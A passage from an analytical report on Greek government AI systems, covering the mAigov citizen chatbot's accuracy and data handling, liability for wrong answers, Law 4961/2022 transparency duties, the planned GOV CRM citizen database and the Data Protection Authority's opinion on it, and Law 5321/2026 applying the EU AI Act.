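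An average score of 4.02 does not mean that 80% of the answers were right, since it could come from uniformly decent replies or from four perfect ones for every useless one. Similarity to a reference answer is also an imprecise measure of correctness, because a reply with one wrong deadline can still resemble the reference closely. The reference answers came from the portal, so the test could not detect an outdated page. The researchers had also developed their own model from the one that judged the answers, which might have slightly favoured theirs in the comparison.

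Despite these faults, the Portuguese test measures accuracy, which mAigov's published figures do not, and it would be easy to repeat in Greece. Anyone can use mAigov, and a person could mark its answers against MITOS after checking MITOS's entries against current law. With 300 randomly chosen questions and a result near 80%, the margin of error would be about four and a half percentage points. Repeating some of the questions in Albanian, Polish or Maltese would also show whether the people for whom the ministry added 24 languages get the same answers as those who ask in Greek.

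## Who answers for errors, and how personal data are protected

In mAigov's first week, Papastergiou promised that the state would always use AI with "absolute respect for citizens' personal data", as To Vima reported. The most concrete safeguard was a limit on storage. *New Greek AI Widget mAigov Goes Live* reports that mAigov keeps users' questions in anonymised form for 20 days and that its makers followed the Microsoft Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft, the supplier, wrote that standard itself, so following it does not replace an outside check.

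mAigov can explain a procedure without knowing who is asking. Its text box still invites personal details, because what people are entitled to depends on their circumstances. In a keyword search, someone might type "carer's allowance". In a chat, the same person may write that her husband has had a stroke, that they live on a small island and that she has left her job to look after him. She has now disclosed health data, which the GDPR (the EU's law on personal data) protects more strictly than most other kinds, and the data concern a man who is not part of the conversation. She hasn't been careless, since a good answer may need all of it.

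Anonymisation software usually looks for names and numbers in a known format, such as a tax number, and deletes or replaces them. Identifying details in a story are much harder to detect. "The only pharmacist on the island, whose wife died in March" contains no name, but any neighbour would know who it is. Under the GDPR, a text is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The ministry does not appear to have published a test of how well its software meets that standard.

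The clearest account of the process is for mAiGreece, the sister assistant for tourists. In its privacy policy, the Ministry of Tourism acknowledges that users may include personal information in their questions and promises that software irreversibly anonymises the text before it is stored. Under the Ministry of Digital Governance's terms of use, the anonymised conversations then stay in the state's cloud for at most 20 days.

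These promises are about storage, but the language model has to process a question to answer it. Unless the software removes personal details before sending the question, a name typed into the box will reach Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. mAigov probably works in much the same way, since it uses the same service and has the same 20-day limit.

Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* states that customers' questions and the model's answers are not available to OpenAI or to other customers, and are not used to train OpenAI's models. But Microsoft stores and processes data to run the service and to look for uses that break its terms, so the ministry's 20 days may not be the only storage period that matters. Under the GDPR, the ministry is most likely the controller, which decides why and how the data are used, and Microsoft a processor working on its instructions.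 If so, a citizen can complain to the ministry without having to work out which supplier handled the question.

### When an answer is wrong

The Ministry of Digital Governance's page *The digital assistant for gov.gr* links to the portal's general terms and privacy policy. The terms of mAiGreece are a better guide to how the government sees responsibility for a chatbot's mistakes. Under those terms, the chatbot's answers are for information only and are not official advice. The two ministries do not guarantee that the answers are accurate or complete, and accept no responsibility for errors or for how people use the information.

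A disclaimer like this may not free the state from liability. Article 105 of the law that introduced the Greek Civil Code makes the state liable for damage caused by its organs' unlawful acts and omissions. A parent who missed a deadline because mAigov gave the wrong date could argue that publishing false information about a public procedure is such an act. The state could answer that the assistant carried a warning and a beta label, and that the parent could have checked MITOS. The argument about checking MITOS would fail if the mistake came from an outdated entry there. No complaint or ruling about mAigov seems to be public, so the question looks untested.

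The parent would also have to prove what the assistant wrote, which the privacy safeguards make harder. mAigov does not identify the user, and its anonymised record is deleted after 20 days. With mAiGreece, closing the browser tab also deletes the user's copy. People often discover a wrong answer only when an office rejects their application, which can take months, and by then a screenshot may be the only evidence. A button to download the conversation, with the date and the catalogue entries behind the answer, would largely solve this without the state keeping any data longer.

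The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. No assessment for mAigov appears to be public, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because the GDPR does not generally require organisations to publish them. The ministry might also argue that an assistant without a login did not need one. Publishing an assessment would still be the simplest way to show what happens to a question after a user enters it and before the software anonymises it.

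### What Law 4961/2022 required

Greece had rules on AI in the public sector before the EU did. The relevant articles of Law 4961/2022 took effect in January 2023, eleven months before mAigov opened. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights organisation, described them in a paper for a forum that Papastergiou's ministry held on 2 July 2025.

Under Article 4, the most demanding, a public body could use AI to make or support a decision affecting someone's rights only if a specific provision of law expressly allowed it and contained suitable safeguards. Article 5 required the body to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before the system began operating, in addition to any assessment under the GDPR. The body had to consider the system's purpose, its technical features, the decisions it would influence, the data it would use and the risks to the people concerned. It also had to weigh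 the expected benefit to society against possible harm, particularly to ethnic, social or age groups and to people with disabilities or chronic illnesses.

Under article 6, a public body had to disclose when its AI system started operating, how it worked, what kinds of decisions it helped make and whether an assessment had taken place. It also had to disclose the parameters behind a decision made with the system's help. Article 7 placed duties on contractors, and article 8 required each public body to keep a register of the AI systems it used. The National Transparency Authority supervised articles 6 and 8.

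How far these rules applied to mAigov is a matter of interpretation. Articles 4 and 5 probably did not cover it, because it gives people information about procedures and makes no decisions. The terms of mAiGreece seem written with article 4 in mind, since they exclude any use of its answers to make or support a decision or an official act. But article 8, as Homo Digitalis summarises it, also covered systems that do not influence decisions, so mAigov arguably belonged in the ministry's register.

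The Cadastre tool is a much clearer case for articles 4 and 5, because it drafts the legal assessment on which a registry director decides. Article 4 covered support for a decision as well as the decision itself, so the director's signature does not take the tool outside it. Registration also plainly affects property rights. On this reading, the Cadastre needed a specific legal provision with safeguards and an assessment before the tool went live. The tool applies the legal rules for each type of contract and drafts the conclusion, so it would be hard for the Cadastre to argue that the software only sorts and summarises documents, as a clerk would.

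The director's review is the main protection against a bad draft, and the Ministry of Digital Governance has itself described a shortage of the people needed for such work. Its *Ανάλυση Συνεπειών Ρύθμισης* (2026), the official analysis of the bill to apply the AI Act, listed problems at the Cadastre that the bill was also meant to address. These included a large backlog of legal checks and a lack of suitable staff, which risked delays and poorer service. The ministry proposed new posts for lawyers, and the bill's list of articles, published by the Hellenic Parliament, includes one on staffing the Cadastre.

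### Four systems in other ministries

Homo Digitalis also checked how public bodies had applied the law in its first two and a half years. Its table covers four systems, all from other ministries, and does not include mAigov or the Cadastre tool.

| System | Ministry | Impact assessment published | Required information published | Register kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, which analyses movement and behaviour | Migration and Asylum | Yes | No | Unknown |
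| Hyperion, which checks identity by biometric data | Migration and Asylum | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Software that collects social media data while imitating human activity | Shipping and Island Policy | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Tool for allocating staff and estimating staffing needs | Interior | Unknown | No | Unknown |

The strongest finding is the "no" in every row for required information, because article 6 was meant to give people this information. "Unknown" is weaker evidence, since a ministry may keep a register that outsiders have never seen, although such a register would be of little use to someone who wanted to know whether software had influenced a decision about them. The column on impact assessments is also stricter than the law, because article 5, as the paper quotes it, required a body to carry out the assessment but not to publish it.

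Four systems chosen by a campaigning organisation can't show how the whole administration behaved. For the social media software, the paper cites the organisation's own 2022 article, which reports that the Coast Guard wanted to buy it but does not prove that anyone ever used it. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority, the independent regulator for personal data, had already fined the migration ministry €175,000 over Centaur and Hyperion. Homo Digitalis described this in 2024 as the largest GDPR fine a public body had received. Publishing an assessment therefore did not mean that a ministry had complied with the rest of the law.

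The Interior Ministry's staffing tool, the closest of the four to everyday administration, is meant to help decide where existing civil servants should work and how many new ones the state needs. The ministry's November 2023 timetable included a pilot in nine public bodies. Homo Digitalis argues that the duties in Law 4961/2022 applied even to the pilot, because the law made no exception for trials, and in 2024 it called on the Data Protection Authority to investigate.

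Whether the organisation is right depends partly on what the tool recommends. A recommendation to move a particular employee to another town affects that person directly and would come under article 4 if an official relied on it, whereas an estimate that a tax office needs ten more people does not single anyone out.

### GOV CRM and a file on every citizen

mAigov's best protection for personal data is that it has so few. GOV CRM, the ministry's planned central system for handling citizens' and businesses' cases, takes the opposite approach. CRM stands for customer relationship management, the name for software that companies use to keep track of their dealings with each customer. The plan includes a call centre, a chatbot, a voicebot, an appointments system and a platform for messages aimed at selected groups.

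The system centres on a "citizen card", which is a database entry, not a physical card. It copies data from the state's original registers into one repository and updates the copy when they change. The data include identity, demographic and contact details, employment, appointments and the history of a person's cases. Employment data come from the labour ministry's ERGANI system, the public sector's staff records and the tax authority. The state could instead leave the data in the original registers and retrieve each item when an official needs it. That can be slower and fails when one register is offline, but it avoids a single store in which one break-in or dishonest employee could expose so much.

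The ministry first asked the Hellenic Data Protection Authority for an urgent opinion on the draft law in December 2024. The Authority replied within two weeks with objections. The ministry made a new request in September 2025, this time with an impact assessment. Further questions, a meeting and another draft followed. On 8 January 2026 the ministry asked for a decision as a matter of extreme urgency, because it had very little time left to build the system. The Authority's resulting opinion, *Γνωμοδότηση 1/2026* (2026), is dated 2 February.

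By then the system's basic design was complete and developers were already building it. The GDPR requires organisations to build in data protection when they decide how a system will work, and the Authority noted that this duty clearly covers large public projects. It did not ask the ministry to give up central storage. It found that the new draft seemed to have dealt with its earlier objections and broadly followed the GDPR's principles, including the rule against using more data than necessary, a point that had concerned it before.

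The remaining objections concern who decides what goes into the file. The draft listed categories of data as examples, "indicatively and not restrictively". The Authority wanted the law to contain a complete list, after a check that each item is needed. It also wanted the law to specify which data come from which register, and for what purpose.

The draft would also have let five ministers and the head of the tax authority settle "technical or detailed" matters by joint decision, including connections to new registers, the categories of data, the storage period and even who the controller is. The Authority answered that these are not technical details. Because the Greek constitution protects personal data, only a law passed by parliament or a presidential decree that parliament has specifically authorised can settle these matters. Ministers may then fill in details but may not add new categories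 of data. Otherwise the state could start with addresses and jobs and later add, say, school records without a vote in parliament.

Another paragraph of the draft would let Papastergiou and one other minister add subsystems to GOV CRM and decide which data those subsystems hold. The Authority did not comment on this paragraph separately, but by the Authority's reasoning, that power also looks too wide.

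Responsibility was also unclear. The draft made Papastergiou's ministry a joint controller with each body whose register supplies data. The Authority asked for a transparent agreement on who does what, especially when people ask to see or correct their data. If GOV CRM shows the wrong employer, for instance, the error may have been in ERGANI already or may have arisen when the data were copied. Without an agreement, each body could send the citizen to the other.

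The Authority held that the platform is only a tool for sending messages to selected groups. A ministry that wants to write to, for example, unemployed people under 30 needs a basis in its own legislation, which must also cover the data involved and how long the ministry keeps them.

The ministry has a reasonable case for the system. In its analysis of the AI Act bill, it wrote that no single framework exists to support people across all administrative procedures and that guidance varies between offices and channels. Under the draft, officials working on a case would see only identity and contact details and the case history, while citizens could view their own data through gov.gr. The system would delete a case history one year after the case closed.

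The main change for AI is that a chatbot would become part of a system that identifies its users. The draft provides for using automated recognition of written and spoken language to deliver services as well as information. For telephone service, the system would first identify the caller, who could then submit an application and receive the result in their gov.gr mailbox. That comes close to what Papastergiou promised for mAigov in 2024. It also makes mistakes more serious, because a misunderstood request could lead to a wrong application in someone's name. The draft does not specify how much of the citizen card the chatbot or voicebot could read.

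The Authority's role here was advisory, so the outcome depended on parliament. The ministry's analysis lists legal certainty and the proper operation of the CRM among the problems that the AI Act bill addressed. This confirms that the bill covered the CRM, but does not show whether the law included the Authority's complete list of data.

### Law 5321/2026 and the AI Act

That bill became Law 5321/2026. The ministry's analysis describes its main features as proposed, and the enacted wording may differ in places.

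For public bodies, the most important proposal was a single register of the AI systems they use. Under Law 4961/2022 each body kept its own register, and outsiders often could not tell whether a body had one. The new register belongs to the ministry's AI secretariat, which can also use the entries to track the national AI strategy's progress. mAigov and the Cadastre tool should both appear in it. The secretariat's position is awkward because it answers to the minister who promotes both systems. The register's stated purpose is recording and supervision, so how much it helps citizens depends on whether they can read the entries.

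For enforcement, the bill made the Data Protection Authority the central market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems against the AI Act and coordinates with sector regulators. It also receives complaints through a single system. In a June 2026 answer published by the Hellenic Parliament, the ministry said that Greece had already named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under article 77 of the AI Act. These bodies can request documents about high-risk systems.

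A complaint has to concern a breach of the AI Act or the Greek law. The parent who received a wrong deadline from mAigov could not complain on that ground alone, and would still have to rely on the ordinary rules of state liability. The bill also set out a procedure for fines, but the AI Act lets each country decide how far fines apply to public bodies.

Law 5321/2026 also amended Law 4961/2022, which the ministry considered no longer fully adequate after the AI Act. For the Cadastre, the most important question is whether and how article 4 changed. The AI Act applies its strictest duties for permitted systems to a list of high-risk uses, including some in employment, public benefits, migration and justice, but the list does not name property registration. Article 4 used a simpler test, whether AI supported a decision that affected someone's rights, so it covered systems that the European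 list may miss. If the amendments replaced that test with the high-risk list, the Cadastre tool could now face fewer Greek requirements than when it started.

A year earlier, while the law was still in preparation, Homo Digitalis had made the related point that the AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems but does not authorise a public body to use them. A ministry still needs a separate legal basis, and under article 4 that meant a specific provision with safeguards.

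Reports of a guide for civil servants on generative AI appeared on 7 December 2026. Such guidance can address the risk that an official pastes a citizen's file into a commercial chatbot to get a quick summary. Registers and impact assessments easily miss this risk because it can arise without a ministry buying any system. The GDPR already applies to such a disclosure, and the official's employer would normally answer for it.
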